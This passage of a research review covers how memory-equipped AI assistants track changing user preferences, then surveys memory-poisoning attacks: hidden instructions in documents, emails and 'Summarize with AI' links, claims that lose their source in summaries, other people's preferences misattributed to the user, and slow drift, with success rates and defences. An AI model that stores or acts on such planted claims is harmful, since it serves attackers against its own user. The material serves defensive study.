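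It has four measures. Belief revision accuracy covers sessions in which the user met new evidence. For each session, it is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the size of the user's real change, so a perfect estimate scores 1 and an estimate that stays at the old stance scores about 0. The drift coherence score covers sessions without new evidence and should be high when the model's estimate doesn't change. The third measure is how often the model acknowledges a contradiction and tries to reconcile it. The fourth, evidence sensitivity, is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the estimate moved, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence.

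Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that follow real preference changes well are poor at resisting false ones. With retrieval, GPT-4o scored 0.83 on revision and 0.61 on drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

The trade-off is hard to accept as it stands, because some of it may come from the drift formula. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the movement of the model's estimate and the movement of the user's actual stance. Cosine similarity is 1 when two movements have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the user's stance doesn't move, the formula gives a perfect score however much the estimate moves. If the stance moves a little, a model loses points for following it correctly. A model that tracks users closely will therefore tend to score badly on drift. Evidence sensitivity avoids this problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 on it,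 compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o. But it measures only whether an estimate moved, so a move in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction.

### Does an implied change have one right answer?

A new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. If sensible people would disagree about what she wants now, a model that picks the Socratic reply has made a reasonable guess, and the benchmark should not count it as an error.

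Li and colleagues tested this on 60 questions. Three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose which of five values described the user afterwards. The majority picked the benchmark's answer for 86.7% of the questions, where chance is 20%, and all three picked it for 70%. On the 36 questions where the event was the only evidence, the majority still picked it for 83.3%.

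The 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the benchmark, so ambiguity can't account for most of the errors. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% on these questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%.

But the annotators had an easier task than the models. They knew which preference was in question and saw the old value next to the event, and every question in their sample involved a change. Their agreement shows that the new value is the most plausible of the five once someone is looking for a change, but not that a careful reader would have suspected a change after months of ordinary conversation.

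Some of STALE's scenarios are open to the same doubt. In one knock-on conflict, a user who has become used to the pace of life in Portland later mentions that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Similarly, the cyclist with a broken leg still owns a bicycle, which may well need maintenance.

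Such inferences may be less reliable for real people than in HorizonBench, where a language model writes the event and the new preferences together so that the event explains the change. In Li and colleagues' own survey, only 17.5% of planned events met their standard for changing preferences. A promotion is a good reason to suspect that a preference has changed, but on that figure it would be a poor reason to overwrite the recorded one. A model taking HorizonBench cannot act on that distinction, because each of the five replies commits to a single value. A real assistant could give the new chief executive a direct answer, see how she reacts, and keep its note about Socratic discussion in the meantime.

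## How can a lasting change be told from a temporary or local one?

Users seldom say how long a new preference will last or where it applies, so an assistant has to judge from indirect signs, such as the user's wording and how often the preference comes up. The new preference should replace the old one only if the change is lasting, because a user whose change is temporary or local will want the old preference again.

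### Why overwriting fails

A parent who likes very hot food may ask for mild recipes for family dinners. An assistant that overwrites old preferences will record that the parent likes mild food, then suggest a bland lunch the next time the parent eats alone. When the parent objects, the assistant changes the record back, and the next family dinner is too hot. Each correction is right for the meal that prompted it but causes the next mistake. Both preferences are valid at once, so the memory needs two notes with different scopes.

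Hossain and colleagues measured regret, which is how far a system's answers fall short of those a fully informed assistant would give. After an abrupt change, the policy that favours the most recent statement had a regret of 0.26, the same as their own system, CAPTURE. When users switched between settings, the policy's regret was 0.35 and CAPTURE's was 0.28. When preferences went back and forth over time, the policy's was 0.39 and CAPTURE's was 0.31.

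### Signs of scope and duration

The clearest sign is the user's wording, such as "for this delivery", "today" or "in stand-ups", which makes the limit explicit. But many requests contain no such phrase, and some users overstate what they want. Someone who writes "never show me another spreadsheet" at the end of a long day will probably need one again soon. Careful readers also disagree about such cases. The three annotators who labelled Hossain and colleagues' simulated events had an agreement of only 0.74 on the scope of a claim and 0.71 on how long it was meant to last.

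Some users never state their preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of expressing a preference, from a direct statement to feedback scattered over several conversations. Models followed preferences less well as they became less explicit.

A request can also apply only to the task at hand. A user who asks for a more formal cover letter has said little about how the assistant should talk to them. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark that uses memories extracted from real conversations, excludes preferences tied to translating, rewriting or summarizing a given text, as well as those that merely reflect the language or culture of the conversation. Excluding preferences tied to a given text is a mistake when a user keeps asking for the same edit. Somebody who has asked for shorter drafts of forty emails probably likes short emails, even though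 each request concerned a single text.

Repetition is therefore useful evidence, especially across several settings. Twenty requests for brevity in stand-ups show only what the user wants in stand-ups. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) inferred preferences from anonymized social-media histories and treated isolated contradictions as noise. An explicit action supporting a preference, such as a like, counted as one point, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counted as half a point. A long-term preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term intent needed 3.

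Those thresholds suit a feed that records more than 4,000 events per user in a month. An assistant that encounters a preference once a week would take almost five months to collect 20 points. Until then it would miss every genuine change, because those also begin as isolated contradictions. The histories cover only 30 days, so even a high score doesn't show that a preference will last. Someone who spent that month planning a wedding could pass the long-term threshold for wedding flowers.

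A stated cause helps because some causes, such as a promotion, usually last longer than others, such as a broken leg. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition, a preference that may disappear when the condition does. But a lasting cause doesn't always change what someone wants, as the HorizonBench survey found for most planned events. A temporary cause can also have lasting effects. Someone who starts cooking during a few months without work may keep it up after finding a job.

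Elapsed time helps show whether a wish still holds if the wish has a natural end. Jiang and colleagues allow interests tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation to expire once the situation is over. Without such an end, a user's silence is hard to interpret. The accountant who wants brief answers in tax season may not mention that preference for nine months and then need it again, and a user who mentioned a nut allergy once in January still has it in December.

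The signs are more reliable in combination. If a user asked for full detail before a design review and, two days later, asks for a short version while preparing for a stand-up, the later request is probably local even though its wording sets no limit. If the signs conflict, it may be better for the assistant to ask the user.

### Remarks that should change nothing

Some remarks that contradict a stored preference are just sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints, and reflect neither a lasting change nor a context shift. Hossain and colleagues built a set of test conversations around such remarks, in which the right response was to leave the stored preferences alone. A policy of accepting only the user's own messages still stored 19.6% of these harmless remarks, because users make their own jokes and typing errors. StateMem, a comparison system that replaces any note a new claim contradicts, stored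 24.1%, and CAPTURE stored 8.9%.

CAPTURE's rate may be lower partly because the researchers trained it to record nothing when a message carries no preference, which was true of about seven in ten events. A system that has to extract something from every message will fill its memory with noise.

Weak hints are harder to dismiss than typing errors. Most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed were signalled only indirectly. The assistant should not change a stored note because of a single hint, but it should still be able to count that hint as evidence if more follow. Jiang and colleagues treat skipped posts this way. They infer nothing from one skip, because the user may dislike the content, be busy or be scrolling quickly, but many similar skips within a short time can count as a dislike.

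### How HabitusMem labels what it remembers

Lu and colleagues built HabitusMem to record these distinctions in the memory itself. A small language model, the writer, reads the log of past interactions and the user's current request, then produces a short list of records. Each record contains a claim about the user, along with its evidence, scope and status. A larger model, the agent, answers or acts using those records without seeing the log.

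In one test, a user asked the assistant to buy food for her dog without naming a brand, flavour or size. The writer's 20 records included these:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brand is ZIWI | Three messages | Always | Active |
| The flavour is chicken | Two messages | Current stock | Active |
| The alternative flavour is beef | One message | Future stock | Active |

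Both flavours are active, and the scope field shows when each applies. The shop had only beef, so the agent ordered beef. The one-off oat-milk order also has a scope, "this delivery only".

The status field distinguishes two reasons a claim can stop guiding answers. A claim is superseded when the user has come to want something else, and retracted when the user has asked the assistant to stop using it, although it may still be true. One user told the assistant to forget a preference for modernist over colonial architecture, then asked for examples of striking contemporary buildings. Three of the four possible answers alluded to the old preference in different words. The record still included the preference, marked as retracted, so the agent recognized all three allusions and chose the fourth answer. If the writer had left the preference out, the agent would have had nothing to compare the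 answers with. But keeping it means the assistant has a record of something the user asked it to forget, and some users would reasonably object.

The writer creates new records from the log whenever the history or the request changes, rather than keeping permanent notes. If it wrongly marks a preference as superseded, it can correct the mistake the next time it writes the records. The process took about 17 seconds of computing per request in Lu and colleagues' tests.

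They trained the writer on four tasks:

- Direct writing turns a raw history and a request into records.
- State update goes through a history in pieces and revises earlier records, marking claims as superseded or retracted where necessary.
- Request projection selects the records that matter for a question.
- Action projection selects the records that matter for a purchase or booking, and preserves exact products, quantities and addresses.

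### How well HabitusMem performs

Lu and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions based on long histories, in which some preferences change and some users ask the assistant to forget things. VitaBench 2.0, by Chen and colleagues, tests an agent that uses software tools to order deliveries, buy from shops and book travel for 56 simulated users, who together have more than 2,000 preferences. These preferences appear, lapse or change between tasks, and the histories include irrelevant and misleading interactions. The agent attempts each of the 771 tasks four times.

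In each pair below, the first figure is for Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and the second for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| What the agent receives | PersonaMem-v2 accuracy | VitaBench average score | VitaBench tasks completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% / 26–27% | 9.0% / 8.3% | 1.8% / 1.3% |
| Mem0 | 47.0% / 41.2% | 28.4% / 26.4% | 6.4% / 4.8% |
| A-Mem | 48.9% / 40.8% | 29.6% / 31.7% | 10.0% / 8.4% |
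| A summary of the history | 48.4% / 43.8% | 31.4% / 31.2% | 7.0% / 8.7% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% / 48.4% | 32.9% / 35.7% | 13.1% / 12.8% |
| HabitusMem as plain text | 52.4% / 46.5% | 32.5% / 33.2% | 17.3% / 13.6% |
| The full history | 56.9% / 52–53% | 33.8% / 31.2% | 13.0% / 11.0% |

On PersonaMem-v2, HabitusMem beat the best competing compact memory method by 4.8 points with Qwen and 4.6 points with DeepSeek. Giving the agent the full history worked better than HabitusMem but took about 62 times as much text. On VitaBench, HabitusMem's average score was higher than the full history's with DeepSeek and slightly lower with Qwen.

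Knowing the user's preferences is only part of the difficulty on VitaBench. Agents given a profile of the user's true preferences still averaged only 33.3% with Qwen and 38.4% with DeepSeek.

PersonaMem-v2 may also be a weaker test of changing preferences than it appears. The writer read only the first 32,000 characters of each history, roughly the first quarter. When Lu and colleagues had the writer read mostly the recent part, accuracy with Qwen fell by 3.1 points. If many questions depended on late changes, reading the recent part should have helped.

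### Do the labels make the difference?

The plain-text version in the table is a control for this question. Lu and colleagues trained another writer on the same examples but removed the evidence, scope and status fields. On PersonaMem-v2, the labelled records were more accurate than plain text by 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 points with DeepSeek. When the agents wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the labels added 3.3 and 3.9 points.

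The results for actions are mixed. With Qwen, the labelled version completed more tasks in at least one of four attempts (56.2%, compared with 49.3%), but the plain version completed more tasks in all four. With DeepSeek, the differences were not statistically significant. An untrained writer that saw the request averaged 34.1% on VitaBench with Qwen, slightly better than HabitusMem.

Most of the gain in answer accuracy seems to come from training the writer to pick out what matters for the current request. When Lu and colleagues hid the request from the trained writer, accuracy fell to about 34% with DeepSeek and 40% with Qwen, which is lower than Qwen's accuracy with no memory.

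The training results also give little evidence that explicit revision matters. Removing the state-update task, which teaches the writer to mark claims as superseded or retracted, raised accuracy by 0.7 points with Qwen and lowered it by 1.1 with DeepSeek. A writer trained further on direct writing alone scored 55.3% and 48.7% respectively, slightly more than the full system. But direct writing teaches little about scope, because every annotated preference the researchers added to its examples had the scope "always".

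Small, purpose-built tests show more clearly what the labels can do. In one, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with their partner, and then asked for a suggestion for themselves alone. Qwen answered all ten such questions correctly with labelled records and seven with plain ones. DeepSeek answered only two correctly, although the labelled records stated the limit every time.

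The agents did worse on retractions. The writer marked all ten, but Qwen followed only one and DeepSeek two. Each agent correctly answered nine of the ten questions about superseded preferences. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten questions, but they suggest that labels preserve information that plain notes lose, and that the agent may still ignore it.

### True preferences in the wrong place

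The DeepSeek result shows the opposite error to overwriting. The assistant stores a true and current preference, then applies it where it doesn't belong.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in messages to third parties. They gave ten models the memories of ten simulated users. Each user's memory held about 152 items, including five style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models wrote messages for 39 formal purposes, such as resolving a tax discrepancy or applying for a bank loan. Three annotators judged which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

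A model that ignored the recipient would apply suitable and unsuitable preferences equally often. Gemini 3 Pro came close to this, applying 88.7% of the suitable preferences and 86.5% of the unsuitable ones. In one failure, a loan application addressed the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". GPT-5.2 best distinguished suitable from unsuitable preferences, applying 87.3% and 41.0% respectively. All ten models could list the preferences when asked, so they weren't failing to remember them. Turning on explicit reasoning made the models apply more preferences of both kinds in the two model families that the researchers tested with and without it.

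A simple instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences sharply reduced how often the models misapplied them. Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate fell to 12.8%, while it still applied 84.9% of the suitable preferences. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 21.5%. Yoon and colleagues emphasize that the instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, but the size of the drop suggests that the models could often recognize an unsuitable preference and weren't checking for one.

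Formal letters have unusually clear norms, but *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on everyday situations. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the circumstances. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version the user has plenty of credit on a wristband, and in the other only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

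When choosing from four replies, the models picked appropriate ones in both situations for 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, both were appropriate for only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs, the models applied the preference in both situations, and a stricter instruction didn't remove this pattern.

Some of these failures are debatable. When the wristband had little credit on it, Claude Opus 5 advised the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later, which someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer. The researchers also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, such as one for eating alone and another for eating with company, though such an answer could be sensible when the assistant is unsure.

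Sometimes a user wants the assistant to set aside much of what it remembers, for instance to get a fresh opinion on a long project. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Memory Usage*, asked four models to rely on memory to a low, medium or high degree. The answers relied heavily on memory at all three levels, with little difference between them.

### When a preference changes an action

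Misapplied preferences are more serious when an agent acts, because the user may never see the details. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied how memories from private life affect the settings an agent chooses in professional software. In one example, the agent's memory includes the fact that the user skims novels. When the agent later merges a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" validation check, although the task calls for a "comprehensive" one.

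The researchers built 105 scenarios covering five traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields. They ran eight models with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed one of the traits. Compared with the run without memories, neutral memories worsened 5 to 12% of the critical settings, and the trait memories worsened 38 to 83%.

These are worst-case figures because an automated process revised each scenario over up to four attempts to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2. They don't measure how often the error happens in ordinary use. Shared vocabulary explains some of the effect. When the researchers replaced each set of memories with one written for a different scenario about the same trait, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

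The effect persisted when Mem0 and two other memory systems stored the preferences. Dabas and colleagues found that these systems often dropped the personal context and turned the preference into a general instruction. If a note that someone skims novels for pleasure becomes a note that they prefer speed, it loses the clue to where the preference applies. Inside Llama 3.3, the only model whose internal activity the researchers analysed, the memories had a similar effect to an explicit instruction to behave that way. Counteracting this effect directly restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

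Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter removed every harmful memory from the 105 scenarios, where private and professional matters are easy to separate. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. For example, it could discard the fact that a user follows Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it implies vegetarianism.

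An assistant can store each preference with limits on where and when it applies. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, treats the tasks, tools and periods that a preference may govern as part of the preference's scope. A user's preference for saving money could then guide restaurant suggestions without affecting how many backups the assistant makes at work.

### Narrowing a preference instead of replacing it

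CAPTURE can store such a limit because one of its six actions is to narrow a preference's scope. Hossain and colleagues tested this on simulated switches between settings, where narrowing was usually the right action, and found that CAPTURE chose it 71% of the time and StateMem 4%. StateMem's low figure follows almost directly from its design. It keeps old versions of a preference but cannot store a narrowed one, so it replaces the preference even when both versions are valid.

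The answers differed much less than the actions did, with a regret of 0.28 for CAPTURE and 0.32 for StateMem. This may be partly because the conversations are short. Replacing a local preference does little harm until the user returns to the old setting, and these conversations have only 12 to 20 turns, with the first change between turns 5 and 12. Someone who uses an assistant for months would return to the old setting many more times.

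## How do false preferences get into an assistant's memory?

The best evidence that people try to plant false memories outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Many web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already in the message box. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real businesses in 14 industries. Free tools generate the links, so a company needs little skill to create them.

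Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, so its findings don't show how many assistants stored a company's claim about itself. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours seen earlier no longer occur.

Planted memories are harder to catch the more they resemble something the user might really have come to want. Here are five ways the README's request for short answers could reach memory, roughly from the least to the most like a genuine change:

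- **Text in a document or tool result.** The assistant reads the request in the file and saves it as the user's wish.
- **A claim that has lost its source.** The assistant summarizes a long session, and the summary lists the request among the user's preferences.
- **A laundered claim.** The user pastes the passage into the chat without noticing the request.
- **Another person's true preference.** The assistant reads that a colleague likes short answers and credits this to its own user.
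- **A small shift, repeated.** Over several weeks, the assistant comes across many slight hints that the user wants less explanation.

One attack can combine several of these. Text from a document, for example, often loses its source later.

### Text in documents and tool results

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested three stages of the first route separately: whether the assistant writes the false memory, whether it retrieves the memory in a later conversation, and whether the memory then changes the assistant's behavior. The simulated attacker could alter a document that the user gave to the assistant but could not access the assistant's memory directly. The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner, and 200 concerned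 actions, such as where to upload files.

For the later stages, they placed false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations, half of them on a related topic. The ranges below cover six models. The first row is for assistants that decide what to save.

| Stage | Preferences, beliefs and manner | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Written to memory | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Retrieved, related topic | 90–95% | 94–98% |
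| Retrieved, unrelated topic | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Changed behaviour once retrieved, related topic | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three stages, related topic | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| All three stages, unrelated topic | 0–1.0% | 0–5.0% |

The near-zero figures for unrelated topics are less reassuring than they look, because a company that wants an assistant to prefer its drinks only needs the memory to work when the user is shopping for drinks. The user sees nothing unusual until that topic comes up.

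The high writing rates depend partly on the attack's wording, which an automated search had refined. With a simpler attack, a fake user review added to the document, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stored under 5% of the false preferences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none, but the other three models still stored 62 to 79%. The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented its documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

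In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) emailed the false claims to five personal agents, each of which could run on several underlying models. The agents stored about 98% of the claims, and about 60% took effect later. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new email address, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. People do change addresses, so this claim resembles a genuine update. The 98% is less surprising given that such agents tend to keep a record of every interaction.

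### How a claim loses its source

An assistant that saves the README's request along with the file name can still treat the request with suspicion later. But when a session grows long or ends, many systems have the model condense it into a few notes, and the file name is easily lost. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that the instructions for this step seldom ask the model to keep the user's statements apart from other text. The resulting note may look exactly like one based on the user's own words. The model also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears in several files is more likely to survive.

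The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 attacks of six kinds. Two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, were tested on it using the same language model. Hermes, which saves information more readily, stored 66.67% of the planted claims, compared with 34.25% for OpenClaw. For attacks that relied on summarizing, the rates were 85.17% and 45.10%. The gap was widest for false facts that sounded worth knowing but contained no instruction to remember anything. Hermes stored 64.50% of these and OpenClaw 8.33%.

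The stored claims also had more effect on Hermes, influencing 64.70% of later sessions, against 17.40% for OpenClaw. Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it runs a search. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 43% for Hermes and about 5% for OpenClaw.

Eager saving presumably also helps Hermes pick up genuine changes, so this looks like the usual tradeoff between accepting false preferences and rejecting real ones. MPBench can't show how much of the gap comes from eager saving, because the agents differ in several ways and it tested only one model. MPBench also simplified some of the attacks to a block of text next to the user's request. The agents had instructions to treat that text as untrusted, which makes the storage rates more worrying.

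### Claims that arrive as the user's own words

The links Microsoft describes use the third route, because a company's request arrives in the user's own message. Microsoft also describes people pasting in prompts from elsewhere that contain instructions to remember something. In both cases, a record of the source would list the user.

The content of a planted claim can still reveal that it was planted. Someone who asks for a summary of one blog post rarely wants the assistant to treat that blog as an authority on finance from then on. A planted claim is harder to spot when it fits what the user was already doing. Hossain and colleagues' README request is an example, because many programmers do want shorter answers.

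Pasted text can express a genuine preference or contain a planted claim. One user may find a set of instructions on a forum, read all of it and want the assistant to follow it, while another may paste the same text without reading to the end. Only the first has expressed a preference, but the assistant receives identical messages from both.

### Another person's preference

In the fourth route, every statement can be true. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social platform where AI agents share tips. The attacker's agent posts a conversation with its own user, who mentions preferring a certain tool. The post correctly names its publisher, and that label stays attached while the victim's agent updates its memory. But inside the quoted conversation, the speaker is labeled only "user", and the victim's memory system takes this to mean its own user.

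The researchers tested five memory systems with six models on 500 requests, such as finding a job listing or a weather forecast. They adjusted the competing tools so that, without an attack, the agent was about equally likely to choose any of them. After reading the post, agents chose the attacker's tool 92.37% of the time on average. In a second version, the agents also passed private information to the tool 69.57% of the time.

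Most of the damage happens when the agent writes the memory. A-Mem credited the preference to the victim's user and dropped the attacker's name in 75.7% of stored entries, Mem0 in 78.1%, and a system called Hindsight in 99.0%. When told to label each entry as belonging to "my owner" or "other", A-Mem and Hindsight labelled every entry "my owner", and Mem0 labelled 92.4% that way. So the systems had attributed the preference to the wrong person, and had not just left out the attacker's name.

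Correct attribution largely solved the problem. When A-Mem or Hindsight retrieved an entry that named the right person, the agent chose the attacker's tool only about 9% of the time. Mem0 also attributed over 90% of entries correctly when the post reported the preference without quoting a conversation. The 92.37% figure therefore seems to depend on a narrow attribution error that developers could probably fix. It was also measured with otherwise equal tools, where even a slight preference can decide the agent's choice.

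Checking the content of each post would not have helped. A language model flagged every comparable post that used the method of Pulipaka and colleagues, but it classed examples from all five categories of request as harmless, understandably, because they contained no false statement about the victim. A memory system could make the same mistake without an attacker. If a user forwards a message in which their partner mentions giving up spicy food, a careless system might record the preference as the user's own.

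### Small shifts that look like gradual change

In the last route, an attacker plants a series of small hints that resemble the gradual change in the programmer who needs less and less explanation. Each hint is too small to count as a contradiction, but together they look like the history of a real change. Waiting for repeated evidence, as Jiang and colleagues did with social-media histories, protects an assistant against a single odd remark, but less well against an attacker who can plant hints repeatedly.

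There is little direct evidence on slow drift. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, including slow drift and attacks that wait for a trigger. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the Regina researcher reports that both kinds could escape checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next. The article supports testing agents over long histories, but it gives no success rates and doesn't explain how small the steps were, so it can't show how often slow drift would change a stored preference.

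*DriftGuard* (2026) describes an attack called MemCollusion, which combines individually innocuous memory fragments that do harm together. According to *MemIncept*, attackers have usually had to choose between memories that work but look malicious and memories that look harmless but do little, and using several harmless-looking ones together can avoid that choice. An assistant that checks each new memory separately might accept them all.

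Planted notes don't have to outnumber true ones to influence an assistant. Dabas and colleagues studied how memories from private life alter an agent's settings at work, and found that a small share of biased memories could have nearly the full effect. Those memories were not planted, but planted notes could presumably influence the agent in the same way.

### What happens after the claim is stored

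An attacker may not have to repeat the claim, because an agent that acts on a planted memory can record what it did, creating a second memory that supports the first. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced such copies through 155 sequences of tasks, using five memory systems. In the basic test, the attacker altered one tool result in the first session, and the agent then did ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. Depending on the system, 18 to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the planted material included copies that the agent had written later.

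Storing the material was a poor guide to its effect:

| Memory system | Planted material stored | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

In one banking example, Graphiti kept the planted text word for word but didn't return it when the agent searched memory, because its searches return short facts about how things are related. Yang and colleagues also counted fragments of planted text as stored. Their storage rate is therefore not a false acceptance rate, since a system can keep a record of a suspicious email without treating its contents as the user's preference.

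The effect was weaker still when the agent already had a long, harmless history. Yang and colleagues gave it about 48 earlier conversations, then a mixture of tasks from all four areas. Four of the five systems still stored the planted material over 95% of the time, but it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. An assistant that has months of history with its user may be harder to poison than most experiments suggest, because a planted memory has to compete with many true ones.

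Even with the long history, the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of the task sequences with Memora, so the risk over a long period remains substantial. One bad answer in twenty is a nuisance when the false preference is about tone, but a single success may be enough for an attacker who has planted an instruction about where to send invoices.

### From the laboratory to real assistants

Laboratory success rates apply to assistants that have already been exposed to the attack. To estimate the danger to an ordinary user, we would also need to know how often that exposure happens, and none of these experiments measures it. Most of them also use refined wording, choose follow-up questions on the right topic, or both. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize tests of an earlier attack, MINJA, for using idealized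 conditions. In those tests, MINJA got over 95% of its false records stored and achieved its aim 70% of the time.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried their attack on commercial products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25, so the problem isn't confined to test software. But the researchers had selected these cases from attacks that had already worked, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories about actions. All the models in the study are at least a generation old.

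The attempts Microsoft found were cruder than most laboratory attacks. They all openly told the assistant to remember something and promoted a real company. Dash, Ge and colleagues also cite cases involving Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but those reports come from security researchers.

Cruder attempts are also easier to find. A search for links that contain suspicious requests would miss a false fact in a shared document, and would certainly miss another person's preference in an honest-looking post. Victims are unlikely to report such cases. For example, a freelancer whose assistant keeps recommending the same invoicing software will probably assume the software is good.

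## Why are recency and source not enough to decide?

The two simplest ways to handle a contradiction are to trust the newest statement and to trust only what arrives through the user's own channel. Both are easy to apply because the assistant can read a timestamp and a source label from its log without interpreting anything. But an attacker can often choose when a planted claim arrives and, to some extent, how. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well any rule can do using only recency and source.

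### Trusting the newest statement

In ordinary conversation, replacing a stored preference whenever something newer contradicts it is hard to beat. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, compared this policy with a memory that keeps a probability for each competing fact. On 385 questions about three long conversations, keeping the newest value scored 72.5% and keeping probabilities scored 69.6%. According to Singh, this is because most facts in such conversations come up only once or are correct in their latest version. On HorizonBench, which contains no attacks, Hossain and colleagues found that the policy followed changed preferences with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.78 for CAPTURE.

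Trusting the newest statement fails when that statement is false or the user didn't mean it. In short scenarios that Singh constructed, this policy was right every time a fact changed cleanly, but only 42% of the time when the fact stayed the same and the later statements were noise. A single planted claim can defeat the policy just by coming last.

A more careful version of the rule would use recency, the time since the stored preference was last written or confirmed. A contradiction today looks suspicious if the user confirmed yesterday that they like detail, and less suspicious if they last confirmed it a year ago. But people sometimes change their minds overnight, and an attacker who controls a document can wait until the stored preference is old.

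### Trusting only the user's channel

Under the second rule, the README can't change the stored preference, however convincing it is and however often the assistant reads it. Singh simulated a softer form of this rule, in which each source has a trust rating and confident wording can't raise a claim above its source's rating. After four trusted statements established a fact, an attacker contradicted it up to 50 times through a source rated 0.2, but the attack never succeeded. When two values compete, a source rated below 0.5 is more likely to be wrong than right, so repeating a claim through it doesn't make the claim more believable.

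The same arithmetic also discounts true claims from low-rated sources. When Singh sent correct information through a source rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A strict source rule would ignore new preferences that a user puts in a shared file, for example, or a colleague's style guide that the user asks the assistant to follow.

A developer could try to avoid this by storing everything and ranking untrusted sources lower when the assistant searches its memory. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on 120 questions about long chat histories, after adding 360 false statements that made up about 1.2% of the memory. One false statement was that the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number is 20. Without a defence, the share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

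The ranking uses a weighted sum of each memory's similarity to the question and its trust score. At the default weights, an untrusted source lowered a memory's ranking score by the equivalent of 0.175 points of similarity. The false statements had a 0.32-point advantage in similarity because they reused the questions' wording, so accuracy rose only to 31.7%. With more weight on trust, the penalty was equivalent to 0.544 points and accuracy reached 47.5%.

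Karunanidhi then removed the attack and had the true evidence arrive through untrusted channels. The heavier weighting cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the search no longer returned any memory containing an answer. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this. Any such scheme must rely on source labels, which record how a claim arrived but not whether it is true.

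### Defences that separate instructions from data

Some defences against prompt injection apply the same idea to everything a model reads. They are designed to make the model follow its instructions and treat outside text only as material to work on.

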